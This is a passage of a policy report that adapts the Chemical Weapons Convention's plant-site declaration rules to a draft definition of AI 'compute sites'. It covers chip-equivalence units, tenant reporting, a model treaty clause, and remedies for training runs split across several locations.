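These gaps would matter little if the plants below the thresholds were harmless. One argument for the thresholds is that large-scale production needs large plants, so the OPCW should concentrate on sites with significant capacity and spare small firms the paperwork. The yearly cap on inspections strengthens this argument. In India, it already limits inspections to about 3 per cent of declared Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs. If lower thresholds doubled the number of declared sites and opened every new one to inspection, that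 share would fall to about 1.5 per cent.

The counterargument is that last year's tonnage is a poor measure of what a plant could make next year. A large plant designed to make one solvent around the clock may be very hard to convert. A small multipurpose plant that makes a pesticide ingredient one month and a drug ingredient the next has flexible equipment and staff who are used to changing the chemistry. If it also handles phosphorus and fluorine, it resembles a nerve-agent plant much more closely than an acetone plant does.

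The Convention's thresholds support this criticism. A site must declare just over one tonne of thiodiglycol, because even a small amount of a mustard-gas precursor matters. The plant with seven phosphorus compounds makes 196 tonnes a year and could presumably make far more than one tonne of something dangerous, yet the state does not have to declare it. The lower threshold for PSF-chemicals was a sensible attempt to cover such plants, but it misses those that divide their output among many products. Even a small PSF-plant that is declared may be exempt from routine inspection.

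The critics have the better case about which plants deserve attention, but lowering the 200-tonne threshold for every DOC would be a poor remedy because it would add many makers of ordinary solvents along with the few plants of interest. Adding together all the PSF-chemicals in a plant before applying the 30-tonne threshold would be more precise. Plant C, with its 53 tonnes, would then have to be declared regardless of where it was or who ran it.

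The burden on small firms would depend on whether a declaration exposed them to inspection. Britain already collects figures on scheduled chemicals from small producers and tells them that reporting does not automatically make them subject to inspection. The OPCW could treat small PSF-plants the same way and use the extra information to decide whether any of them warranted inspection under a revised threshold.

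## Writing a definition of a compute site

Large data centres hold thousands of the specialised chips that AI developers use to train and run their models. Like the chemical rule, a rule that made states declare large collections of these chips would need a boundary, a quantity to add up inside it, and someone to report the total. A "compute site", a proposed counterpart of the plant site, would be a set of AI chips that a state counts together and declares as one facility.

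Much of the Convention's definition carries over, because a data centre also consists of equipment in buildings on shared land. But chips are easier to move than reactors, and a company can use them from another continent without employing anyone on the site.

### Servers, halls and campuses

In a data centre, the Convention's unit corresponds to a server, which often holds eight AI chips, or to a rack, the cabinet that holds the servers. Either can do useful work by itself, like a reactor with its tank and pumps. The rack is the better match for machines such as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, in which 72 chips work as a single computer.

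The comparison fails when the operator reassigns or moves servers. In a chemical plant, pipes determine which reactor feeds which, and engineers need time to move them. Software can put a thousand servers on one training run in the morning and divide them among a hundred customers in the afternoon. A server also fits in a van, so a state that declares one in March can't assume it will be in the same place in September, as it could with a reactor.

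*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to deal with this by tracking the chips themselves. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans. Under its draft treaty, each state would submit a register of its chip clusters, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. Each state would also give 14 days' notice before moving any chips and wait for approval.

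A chemical plant corresponds to a data hall, a room or building with its own racks, power distribution and cooling. A hall is about as self-contained as a plant, and inspectors could plan a visit hall by hall. But the division into halls hardly affects the total. Counting A and B as one plant lowered North's total only because of the rule on intermediates, and chips have no intermediates. If one hall holds 4,000 chips and the next holds 7,000, the building holds 11,000 whether they count as one hall or two. A compute rule could therefore leave out the middle level and avoid the confusion between plants and units that causes many mistakes in OCPF declarations.

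A campus corresponds to a plant site. The match is close when one company runs three neighbouring data centres, but the unsolved question of how near the parts of a site must be to each other applies to campuses too. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), which makes data centres report their energy and water use, the number of reports can depend on the answer. The regulation treats a campus as "a facility that houses more than one data centre" and requires a separate report for each data centre. But a single data centre can also be "a group of structures", and the regulation gives no test for telling such a group from a campus.

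An operator might have four neighbouring buildings, each with computing equipment that needs 400 kilowatts. The regulation applies from 500 kilowatts. The operator must report if the buildings count as one data centre, because together they need 1,600 kilowatts, but not if they count as four data centres on a campus.

The European form would not help anyone check the answer, because it records a data centre's location as the code of its local administrative unit, roughly a municipality. That is even less precise than the single point on the OPCW's forms. The European Commission's draft amendment, *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), lists location among the definitions it would improve or replace.

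### Power, cooling, networks and security

A data centre campus has most of the common infrastructure that the Convention lists, but four services matter more than the rest.

| Service | Where the match holds | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Power | A campus substation serves every building, like North's boiler house | The public grid also serves unrelated neighbours |
| Cooling | Central chillers can serve several halls | Many halls have their own cooling, so separate chillers prove little |
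| Network | Fast links let halls work on one task, as pipes let plants share a process | Links can also run between cities |
| Security | A guarded gate shows who controls entry | Tenants may lock their own areas inside, and the Convention's list has no such item |

Power is the most useful of the four to an inspector, because the company that supplies a large data centre knows how much power it draws. But as in the chemical rule, a shared supply should not be enough to make two data centres one site. Otherwise, all the data centres on one substation would count as a single site.

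The network is the hardest part to define. "Local integration" works for chemical plants because closeness and a working connection usually go together. Few companies pipe an intermediate across a country. Optical fibre can connect two halls 50 metres or 500 kilometres apart, although distance adds delay, so chips can be integrated without being local. Two companies can also keep separate networks in the same building, which makes their chips local but not integrated. Whoever drafts the rule has to decide whether to require closeness, require a fast link or accept either one. That choice determines how the rule treats training spread over many places.

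### Comparing different chips

Tonnes of acetone can be added up directly, but simply counting AI chips would be misleading because they differ greatly in speed. The usual solution is to convert them into H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia data-centre chip. Scher and colleagues set one H100-equivalent at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If a newer chip is two and a half times as fast, 4,000 of them count as 10,000 H100-equivalents.

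The number format matters because chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers. An H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. A threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second, which the US government chose in 2023, equals about 101,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic but only about 51,000 in 8-bit arithmetic. The draft treaty reduces this difference by multiplying the number of operations per second by the number of bits in each. An H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is 989 × 16 = 15,824 trillion, and its 8-bit score is almost the same.

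A second difficulty is deciding which chips are AI chips. Chips for games or scientific simulation can also train models, and Scher and colleagues accept that no clear line separates them. They would count any chips that someone could configure for AI, as long as the total capacity is large enough. This is broader than the Convention's approach, which names its chemicals or defines them by their structure, and it would include some weather-forecasting supercomputers.

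The examples below use a threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents. The number is illustrative, but there is a practical argument for a threshold near it. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents without being told where they are. They are unsure about sites of 1,000, and expect that sites with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. A threshold of 10,000 would therefore cover sites that other states have some chance of finding if a government fails to declare them, an advantage the OPCW lacks with a plant that makes 201 tonnes of acetone.

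### Capacity or computing done

The Convention's thresholds measure a flow, the tonnes that a site makes in a year. A compute rule could also use a flow, the number of operations that the chips perform in a year. Or it could use a stock, the capacity of the chips on the site. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that the total number of operations in a training run is a rough guide to how capable the model could be, while operations per second show whether a cluster could carry out such a run in a reasonable time. Researchers write the first as FLOP and the second as FLOPS, abbreviations that would be easy to confuse in a legal text.

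The argument for a flow is that unused chips don't train models. A company with 12,000 barely used chips is like a company with a large reactor that runs for two weeks a year, and the Convention does not take the reactor's size into account. A flow also fits the concern behind most proposals, the amount of computing that goes into a model.

But inspectors would find a flow much harder to check. A chemical plant buys raw materials and ships products, so inspectors can do a mass balance. Computing leaves little behind except electricity bills and logs, and the operator keeps the logs. If each H100 needs about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server, 10,000 of them would use about 114 gigawatt-hours in a year at constant full load. A bill for 57 gigawatt-hours would suggest that the chips ran at half load on average, but it would not show whether they were training a new model or answering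 customers' questions.

Chips are easier to check because inspectors can count them. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 eight-chip servers. Three inspectors who each checked one server a minute would finish in about seven hours, well within the 24 hours that the Convention allows at an OCPF.

A limit on the number of chips at a site also limits how much computation the site can perform in a given period. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their maximum 8-bit speed, would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. On the same assumptions, 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ in 28 hours and 10²⁶ in 117 days. In 2023, the US government wanted developers to report training runs of 10²⁶ operations. A site at the illustrative threshold could carry out three such runs in a year.

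The stock can change during the year, so the rule must also specify when to count it. The EU regulation uses a weighted average if a data centre's installed equipment changes. The alternative is the highest figure on any day. The table compares both with a flow, the chips' total busy time, in which one chip that is busy all year counts as one.

| Chips on the site, in H100-equivalents | Highest stock | Average stock | Computing done |
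|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 all year, idle 40 per cent of the time | 12,000 | 12,000 | 7,200 |
| 30,000 from 1 October, always busy | 30,000 | 7,600 | 7,600 |
| 9,000 all year, always busy | 9,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |

With a threshold of 10,000, the site in the second row would be declarable only if sites were measured by their highest stock. Yet its chips would perform about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations between October and December at the speed assumed above, enough for two of the training runs that the US government wanted to know about. An annual flow would miss those runs for the same reason that the Convention misses a site whose production is split between two calendar years.

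The highest stock is the best choice for the threshold. It catches every site that the other two measures catch, because a chip can't be in use for more than the whole year. It also answers the objection that last year's tonnage is a poor guide to what a plant could make next year. Its main defect is double counting. If a company moves 11,000 chips from one campus to another in July, both campuses must be declared for that year. The Convention allows similar double counting when it counts both A's intermediate and the product that B makes from it. Taking the national total on a single date would remove the duplicate.

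Flow is still useful once a site is declarable. EU operators report when their installed equipment (a stock) reaches 500 kilowatts, and they then give their energy use for the whole year (a flow). An authority could compare the two and ask why a supposedly idle site used so much electricity.

The rule should also cover chips in storage. The EU regulation counts only installed equipment, so a company could keep 5,000 chips in boxes beside a hall with space for them without counting them. Under the draft treaty, even broken and surplus chips count until the treaty's technical body certifies their destruction.

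### Landlords, tenants and cloud providers

The Convention assigns each plant to whoever has operational control. One company usually makes all the decisions about how a chemical plant runs, but several companies may share such decisions at a data centre.

The EU regulation distinguishes three kinds of data centre. A company runs an "enterprise data centre" for its own needs. In a "colocation data centre", the operator provides space, power, cooling and security, and the customers install and manage their own servers. In a "co-hosting data centre", the operator provides the servers too. The operator reports in all three cases.

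Suppose a landlord, Harbour, rents one building to two cloud providers, Ash and Birch, which let customers use their servers over a network. Each provider installs 6,000 H100-equivalents. Cedar, a company that develops AI models, rents all 12,000.

Harbour can cut the power to every chip but can't choose what the chips compute. Ash and Birch decide which customers use their servers and can revoke that access. Cedar chooses the model and starts the training run, though its staff may never enter the building.

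| Who counts as the operator | Site totals, in H100-equivalents | Declarable above 10,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour, the landlord | 12,000 | Yes |
| Ash and Birch, the tenants | 6,000 and 6,000 | No |
| Cedar, the developer | 12,000 | Yes |
| Cedar, if it rents all of Ash's chips and half of Birch's | 9,000, with 3,000 left over | No |

The Convention treats each tenant in an industrial park as having its own plant site, which points to the second row. This is tolerable for chemicals because a tenant can't briefly borrow a neighbour's reactor. But if a fast link joins Ash's and Birch's chips, Cedar can borrow them together and train one model on all 12,000 without any declaration.

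Treating Cedar as the operator would catch this case, but the site would have no stable boundary, because it would appear when Cedar signed its contracts and disappear when they ended. In the last row, Cedar could drop below the threshold by renting fewer chips, even if every server stayed in place. A developer that rented 6,000 chips here and 6,000 in another country would also have no single place for inspectors to visit.

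Harbour is easier to find and can't move the building, but a landlord may know how much power a tenant uses without knowing what is in the racks. The EU regulation allows for this. In their first two reports, colocation operators that could not gather certain figures were to estimate how much of the computer-room floor their information covered. They can also collect their customers' figures through an anonymous internal system.

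Counting all the chips in a landlord's building together can also exaggerate the risk. If 110 small firms each kept 100 chips in Harbour's building, the total would be 11,000 even if no one ever used them together, and the state would have to make an unnecessary declaration. But counting tenants separately could leave two tenants with 6,000 chips each undeclared, which could hide a large training run. A rule that errs toward counting the whole building therefore does less harm.

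Much of the difficulty comes from using one test, operational control, to decide both which plants to add together and whose site they form, as the Convention does. A compute rule could instead add up all the chips in a place, whoever controls them, and divide the reporting according to what each company knows. Harbour would report its tenants and the power it supplies to them. Ash and Birch would report their chips and their largest customers, and the government would add up the chips.

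The authority could also check the two sets of reports against each other. If Harbour supplied Ash with 7.8 megawatts but Ash reported only 3,000 H100s, which should need about 3.9 megawatts, the authority would have a good reason to visit. The Secretariat similarly compares one state's exports with another's imports.

### Definitions already written

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 defined a large computing cluster in October 2023. The definition covered machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter" and "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s", with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI (Federal Register, 2023). The order required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster to report its location and total computing power.

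"Transitively" means that two machines count as connected even if they are linked only through other machines. Read literally, the clause could join the machines of unrelated companies into one cluster. If Ash and Birch had 60,000 H100s each and both used the landlord's fast switch, the building would contain one cluster of 120,000, which is above the limit of about 101,000. With separate networks, it would contain two clusters of 60,000, both below the limit. The order did not explain who "possesses" a cluster when two companies each own half of it.

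The order also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign customer that trained a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. Such a rule can reach a company like Cedar through its cloud provider, without treating Cedar as the operator of a site.

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which also collects American chemical declarations, proposed a permanent reporting rule. The version in the Federal Register (2024) dropped the requirement that a cluster sit in a single data centre and raised the minimum link speed to more than 300 gigabits per second. A cluster spread across several buildings would count if its links were fast enough, while two halls in one building joined by a 200-gigabit link would no longer count as one cluster. The proposal also closed two loopholes in the arithmetic by telling companies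 to count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, and to ignore "sparsity", a technique for skipping zeros that inflates a chip's advertised speed.

Companies would have reported every quarter, including on any cluster they planned to acquire in the next six months. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters. Comments closed in October 2024, and President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. The bureau does not appear to have issued a final rule or formally withdrawn the proposal. The proposal also relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information from industry, so a later administration might be able to revive it without the old order.

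The EU regulation is still in force, but it is meant to measure sustainability. At 1.3 kilowatts per H100, its threshold of 500 kilowatts would power only about 385 chips, and a data centre with no AI chips must also report if it needs that much power. The regulation does not use network links. According to a law firm's summary, Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), the Commission's revised draft of July 2026 keeps the threshold, lets smaller data centres report voluntarily and exempts those that support defence. The Commission had not yet adopted the draft. A treaty on AI could hardly copy the defence exemption, because governments would worry most about each other's military computing.

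The November 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has by far the lowest threshold of any written with AI in mind. It covers any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if more than 25 gigabits per second can pass between their servers, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". Three servers with eight H100s each in one building would therefore be covered. The draft also forbids states from splitting up or reassigning chips to evade the rule, while the Convention has no such ban for plant sites.

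Two later American texts use other measures. The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, an order from July 2025, defines a data centre project as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of "new load" for AI work. That could power about 77,000 H100s, before cooling. Such projects can qualify for loans, grants and tax incentives, according to a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). Companies therefore want to exceed this threshold, so the definition has never been tested against attempts to stay below it.

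The other text was a draft rule on chip exports. PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg, reports that approvals would have depended partly on how much computing power the end user requested, so the rule would have counted computing power by customer instead of by site. The administration withdrew the draft in March 2026. A former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreements inside the administration about how to lead the world in AI while protecting national security (Freifeld 2026).

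The table leaves out the export draft, which did not define a facility.

| Text | Quantity | Location | Network links | Owner or operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁰ operations per second | A single data centre | Over 100 Gbit/s | Whoever acquires, develops or possesses the cluster reports |
| Commerce proposal, 2024 | More than 10²⁰ operations per second | Not used | Over 300 Gbit/s | As above |
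| EU regulation | At least 500 kW of installed equipment | Each data centre separately | Not used | The operator reports |
| Draft treaty, 2025 | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Same place is enough | Over 25 Gbit/s, or joint work, is enough | Not used |
| US permitting order, 2025 | More than 100 MW of new load | One "facility" | Not used | Not used |

None of the five uses ownership to decide which chips to add together. Those that mention owners or operators do so to determine who sends in the report. This departs from the Convention, and the case of Ash and Birch suggests that the departure is right.

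### A model clause

The following clause is this report's own draft and comes from no treaty or proposal.

> 1. A compute site is all the AI chips, installed or stored, in one building or one group of buildings, whoever owns or uses the chips. Buildings form a group if each stands within one kilometre of the next and they have one operator or share a private data network.
>
> 2. A state shall declare every compute site whose capacity exceeded 10,000 H100-equivalents on any day of the previous calendar year.
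>
> 3. The building operator shall report each tenant and its power supply to the National Authority. Each company that controls chips shall report their number and type, and any customer using over 1,000 H100-equivalents.
>
> 4. No one may divide a site to avoid declaration.

The reasons for each phrase are as follows.

- **"all the AI chips"**: An annex would have to define these, preferably as any chips that someone could configure for AI. The clause has no counterpart to the Convention's "plant", because dividing a building into halls does not change the total.
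- **"installed or stored"**: Boxed chips count, since a company could install them soon after the declaration.
- **"in one building"**: Everything under one roof counts together, even without a link between the tenants' networks. Harbour's building has 12,000 H100-equivalents and is declarable.
- **"one operator or share a private data network"**: The operator is whoever manages the building's power, cooling and entry. The network test prevents a landlord from splitting a campus by putting each building in a different company's hands. "Private" excludes the public internet, which would connect everyone.
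- **"within one kilometre of the next"**: The Convention has no such number. One kilometre is arbitrary, and a company could build just beyond it. Measuring from each building to the next keeps a long campus together.
- **"whoever owns or uses the chips"**: This removes operational control of the chips from the count. Selling half of them to a subsidiary, or to a stranger, changes nothing.
- **"capacity exceeded 10,000 H100-equivalents"**: The threshold is a stock. The annex should define the unit by operations and bits, as the draft treaty does, and let experts revise the number. Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that any fixed threshold will become outdated as developers learn to train capable models with less computing.
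- **"on any day of the previous calendar year"**: The highest figure counts, so 30,000 chips that arrive in October are declarable. A state would still learn of a new site only after the year had ended. The American proposal, with its quarterly reports on future plans, was better in this respect, at the cost of more paperwork.
- **"each tenant and its power supply"**: Landlords report only what they can be expected to know.
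- **"number, type and any customer"**: Ash and Birch would report 6,000 each and would both name Cedar, so the authority could see that one developer was using the whole building. The figure of 1,000 keeps ordinary cloud customers out of the reports. Tenants report to the government directly, which spares them from showing their customer lists to a landlord. Those with only a few chips would need an exemption.
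- **"No one may divide a site to avoid declaration"**: The draft treaty has a similar ban. An authority would have to prove the motive, which is hard when a company also has commercial reasons to build elsewhere. The ban would work best against changes that exist only on paper.

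## Testing the definition against training spread over many places

Companies have to move chemical intermediates physically, but data can travel between cities by cable. If a company can train one AI model in several cities at once, a definition based on "local integration" will leave out some large training runs. Whether a company can do this depends mainly on how much data the sites have to exchange.

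### What the sites have to exchange

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, software feeds the model pieces of text, measures how well it predicts them, and works out how to adjust each parameter. Researchers call the list of adjustments a gradient. To save time, a developer runs copies of the model on many groups of chips, each working on different text. After every step, the groups average their gradients to keep the copies identical.

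A gradient has one number for each parameter, so at 16 bits per number, the gradient for a model with 72 billion parameters takes up 144 gigabytes. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes 400 gigabits per second as a standard speed in modern data centres. Sending the gradient once at that speed takes about three seconds. Over a 500-megabit-per-second internet connection, it would take 38 minutes. If each training step needs less than a minute of computing, the chips would be idle nearly all the time.

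Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced a way around this in 2023, called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training). Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. It then sends only the difference between its parameters at the start and end, and the sites combine these differences into a new common model. Exchanging data once every 24 steps, for example, cuts the total data sent by a factor of 24. Later versions also compress the data and send the model in pieces, which spreads the traffic more evenly over time.

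Each site still holds a whole copy of the model, usually split among its own chips, which need fast links to each other. "Local integration" therefore still describes each site fairly well, but not the training run as a whole.

The latest version comes from Google. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) calculated how fast the links between data centres must be for the chips to spend 90 per cent of their time computing. The table gives their results for a model with 5 billion parameters and one-second steps.

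| Method | Two data centres | Eight data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange after every step | 104 Gbit/s | 183 Gbit/s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 1.7 Gbit/s | 3.0 Gbit/s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo with 4-bit compression | 0.43 Gbit/s | 0.75 Gbit/s |

A model 20 times as large would need links about 20 times as fast if each training step took the same time. But larger models often take longer per step, and five-second steps would reduce the required speed to about a fifth of that.

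### The largest runs so far

Douillard's team at Google has also tried the method over real distances, training a 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips in four regions of the United States. Each step took about as long as it did with all eight groups in one data centre. Exchanging gradients after every step over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The team acknowledges that this comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because a company planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth in advance.

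In separate tests at sizes up to 9 billion parameters, the models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. At the largest size, they averaged 68.0 on text benchmarks, compared with 67.8 for the conventionally trained model, and 55.3 on image benchmarks, compared with 56.2.

A 12-billion-parameter model is small by current standards, but there is a design on paper for training a much larger one. Sevilla and Troynikov concluded in 2025, according to Rahman, that a developer could connect 23 large data centres with 4,800 kilometres of fibre and train one model on all of them, using 10 gigawatts of power.

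Volunteers and small companies have trained a larger model than Google did in its test, with far fewer chips than a large company has. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that participants trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, but no more than 20 at once. Each had at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. They alternated 20 minutes of computing with about 70 seconds of exchanging data, so their chips were busy 94.5 per cent of the time.

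The 70 seconds is hard to reconcile with the link speeds given in the paper, which are at most 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. A full update at 32 bits per number would be about 290 gigabytes, which the run compressed by a factor of 146 to about 2 gigabytes per participant. Uploading 2 gigabytes at 110 megabits per second takes about 145 seconds, and downloading the updates of 19 other participants at 500 megabits per second takes about ten minutes. The timing would fit if the speeds were really in megabytes, which would make the links eight times as fast. Even then, the download speed would be at most 4 gigabits per second, a hundredth of the standard speed inside a data centre.

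The finished model scored 67.1 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a model of similar size trained in a conventional data centre. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6 against Llama 2's 84.3. These scores show that the method works at this size, but Llama 2 dates from 2023, so they don't show that it can match the best current models. Rahman puts the run at 4.8 × 10²³ operations, less than 1 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out in August 2025.

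Lidin and colleagues call this the largest run of its kind. 0G Labs (2026), a rival company, disputes that in a press release, saying it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025 over ordinary 1-gigabit connections. The two claims may not conflict, because Lidin's team counts computing as well as model size, and a large model trained briefly can use less computing than a smaller one trained for longer. 0G Labs says it will retrain its model in public and release the results, which would make its claim easier to check.

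Older runs are now mainly of historical interest. INTELLECT-1 trained a 10-billion-parameter model in 2024, using up to 112 H100s at 14 locations, or "nodes". Its chips were busy about 82 per cent of the time, although they exchanged data less often than the chips in the Covenant run.

None of these runs comes close to 12,000 H100-equivalents. Twenty participants with eight B200s each have 160 chips, or roughly 360 H100-equivalents. But a company with three large sites would have fewer copies of the model to synchronize than Covenant or Google did. Google found no clear loss of quality between two and eight groups, and a slight loss at 16. Researchers have therefore tried training across well over three places, but not with as many chips at each place as such a company would have.

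### Twelve thousand chips in one place and in three

Suppose Cedar, the AI developer, now owns 12,000 H100-equivalents and runs its own buildings. It can put them in three halls of 4,000 each, either next to each other or in three different cities.

If the halls are on one campus, within a kilometre of each other and under one operator, they form one compute site under the model clause. The site has 12,000 H100-equivalents, which is above the threshold of 10,000, so the state declares it. If the halls are in three cities, they are three sites of 4,000 each, and the state declares none of them. A private cable between the cities does not change this, because shared networks count under the clause only for buildings within a kilometre of each other.

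At the speeds assumed earlier, 12,000 H100-equivalents in one place would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 97 days. If spreading them across several sites wasted a fifth of their work, the same run would take about 122 days. Cedar would have trained much the same model about 25 days later, without the run appearing in any declaration.

The clause also forbids dividing a site to avoid declaration. Cedar could reply that no single city had enough spare electricity, which might well be true. As with the sale of North's plant, an ordinary business decision can take the chips off the list.

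### Counting chips joined by fast links

The first remedy is to add a sentence to the clause so that chips joined by links of more than 25 gigabits per second count as one site, wherever they are located. The figure comes from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

The rule would catch Cedar if it trained conventionally. Google's figures imply that three data centres exchanging gradients after every step would need about 140 gigabits per second between them, even for a model with 5 billion parameters. With Decoupled DiLoCo they would need about 2.3, and the rule would miss them. Training a model with 100 billion parameters and one-second steps this way would take about 45 gigabits per second, but compression would cut that to about 11.

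Lowering the limit would not help much. At 1 gigabit per second, the rule would count a link as evidence of a shared computer even if it were only as fast as some household connections. It would join universities, offices and cloud companies into enormous sites, although most of them would never train anything together.

Even at 25 gigabits, the burden would fall mainly on cloud providers. They run fast cables between their campuses for backups and customer traffic, so a provider's entire network might count as one site. Even its smallest hall would then be part of a declarable site, which might span several countries.

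An inspector could check a link's capacity from the equipment at each end and the cable contract, but would find it much harder to establish what the link carried. Rahman rates monitoring internet traffic as a very weak defence against both companies and governments, because nearly all traffic is encrypted and operators can vary its volume. Baker and colleagues describe a more direct method, in which devices that both sides have vetted intercept the data passing between chips. These devices could be fitted to existing hardware but still need a good deal of engineering, and inspectors would first have to know where the chips were.

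The link test is useful for neighbouring buildings, where the model clause already relies on a shared network. Between cities, it covers the old way of training but not the methods that make training over long distances practical.

### Counting everything one company controls

Under the second remedy, a state declares any company that controls more than 10,000 H100-equivalents in total, wherever they are. Cedar would have to report its 12,000 chips and list its three halls, regardless of the links between them. If "control" includes the right to decide what the chips compute, Cedar would also have to count any chips it rented.

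Including rentals matters because a developer can divide a training run among several cloud providers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this with splitting bank transactions to stay below the amount that banks must report. If each provider reported only its own halls, nobody would add up the compute that the developer rented across all of them. The authority would need reports on large customers from providers whose sites were individually too small to declare.

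The rule does not cover groups of independent owners. If Cedar, Ash and Birch each owned 4,000 chips and trained one model together as partners, no company would exceed the threshold. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) separates training distributed over several clusters from training decentralised among contributors from a community, two cases often confused in policy debates. A control rule suits the first case. Covenant's participants belong to the second, because they joined and left as they pleased and nobody could order them to continue.

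A border can have the same effect as a partnership. If two of Cedar's halls were abroad, each government would count only 4,000 chips unless Cedar's home state also counted the chips abroad. Two states might then declare the same chips. That would do less harm than leaving them out, provided both declarations gave the address of each hall.

The rule would add little to the reporting burden of the largest cloud companies, since most of their chips are probably at declarable sites already. It would add more for companies with many small installations. A retailer with 20 H100-equivalents in each of 600 shops would have to report all 12,000, although they would be very hard to use together for training.

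Inspectors could begin at the company's head office. Chips are expensive enough to appear in purchase invoices, asset registers and insurance policies, and rented ones appear in contracts. The inspectors could then pick a few halls at random and count the chips. At the pace assumed earlier, three inspectors could check a hall of 4,000 H100s in under three hours. They would not have to decide whether the halls were working together, which software can change overnight.

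This is the best of the three remedies for Cedar's case, but it has the same difficulty with subsidiaries as the chemical definition. A company could place each hall under a separate firm with its own directors and still decide what all the chips did. The legal test would have to depend on who chose the workloads as well as who held the shares.

### Counting a whole country's chips

The third remedy copies the aggregate national data that states declare for scheduled chemicals. Each state would report how many AI chips of each type were on its territory on a given date, without naming their owners. The total would include Cedar's 12,000 H100-equivalents and those of the three partners, wherever they were.

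The total would be most useful for comparison with the declared sites. If a country reports 500,000 H100-equivalents and its declared sites hold 470,000, the other 30,000 must be somewhere else. They might include Cedar's three halls, or they might belong to 300 firms with 100 each, and inspectors could not tell which from the figures alone.

They would also have to be very accurate. If the national count were wrong by 3 per cent, the error would be 15,000 H100-equivalents, more than Cedar has. In a country with only 20,000, a missing 12,000 would be hard to overlook. National totals are therefore a better check on small countries than on the United States or China, which have the most advanced AI industries.

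Chips suit this kind of accounting better than chemicals do. A few companies make nearly all advanced chips, so Scher and colleagues propose tracking new ones from the factory onwards. A government could ask sellers for their records instead of surveying every small owner. An international body could then compare those sales with the totals importing states declared, much as the OPCW matches imports with exports.

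Inspectors could check serial numbers at a sample of sites against the sales records. If a batch were missing, they would know from those records whom to ask, which they couldn't learn from a national total alone. But older chips might have changed hands several times, and the importing state's figures would not include smuggled ones. Governments and sellers would do most of the work, although small owners would have to report resales and scrapped chips to keep the totals accurate.

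A more ambitious register would verify each chip's location by exchanging signals with it. A server in a known place would send the chip a coded message and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance. Rahman considers a register with such checks one of the strongest defences against dispersed training, but many chips already in use lack the necessary features.

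The table shows how the rules apply to 12,000 H100-equivalents in five arrangements, assuming that the campus halls have fast links and that "slow" means below 25 gigabits per second.

| Arrangement | Model clause | Fast links | Common control | National total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar has three halls on one campus | Declared | Declared | Declared | Included |
| Cedar has halls in three cities, with fast links | Not declared | Declared | Declared | Included |
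| Cedar has halls in three cities, with slow links | Not declared | Not declared | Declared | Included |
| Three partners have one hall each, with slow links | Not declared | Not declared | Not declared | Included |
| 120 unrelated firms have 100 each, with slow links | Not declared | Not declared | Not declared | Included |

A national total does not distinguish between the last two rows, although the partners may be training a powerful model and the 120 firms are not. Combining it with the control rule would cover more than any rule alone. The control rule would identify Cedar, and the national total would show whether enough chips were missing from the declarations to justify looking for partners.

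### Lowering the threshold

The simplest change would keep the model clause and lower the figure of 10,000. A threshold of 3,000 would cover all three of Cedar's halls. Cedar could respond by building a hall in a fourth city and putting 3,000 chips in each hall.

The number of sites a lower threshold would add depends on how many medium-sized collections of chips exist, and a reliable count would need something like the register described above. Dividing the number of chips outside declared sites by the new threshold gives an upper limit. If all those chips sat in halls just above the threshold, each million H100-equivalents would add the following number of sites.

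| Threshold, in H100-equivalents | Fewest sites that keep 12,000 undeclared | Most new sites per million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 | – |
| 3,000 | 4 | About 330 |
| 1,000 | 12 | About 1,000 |
| 16 | 750 | About 62,500 |

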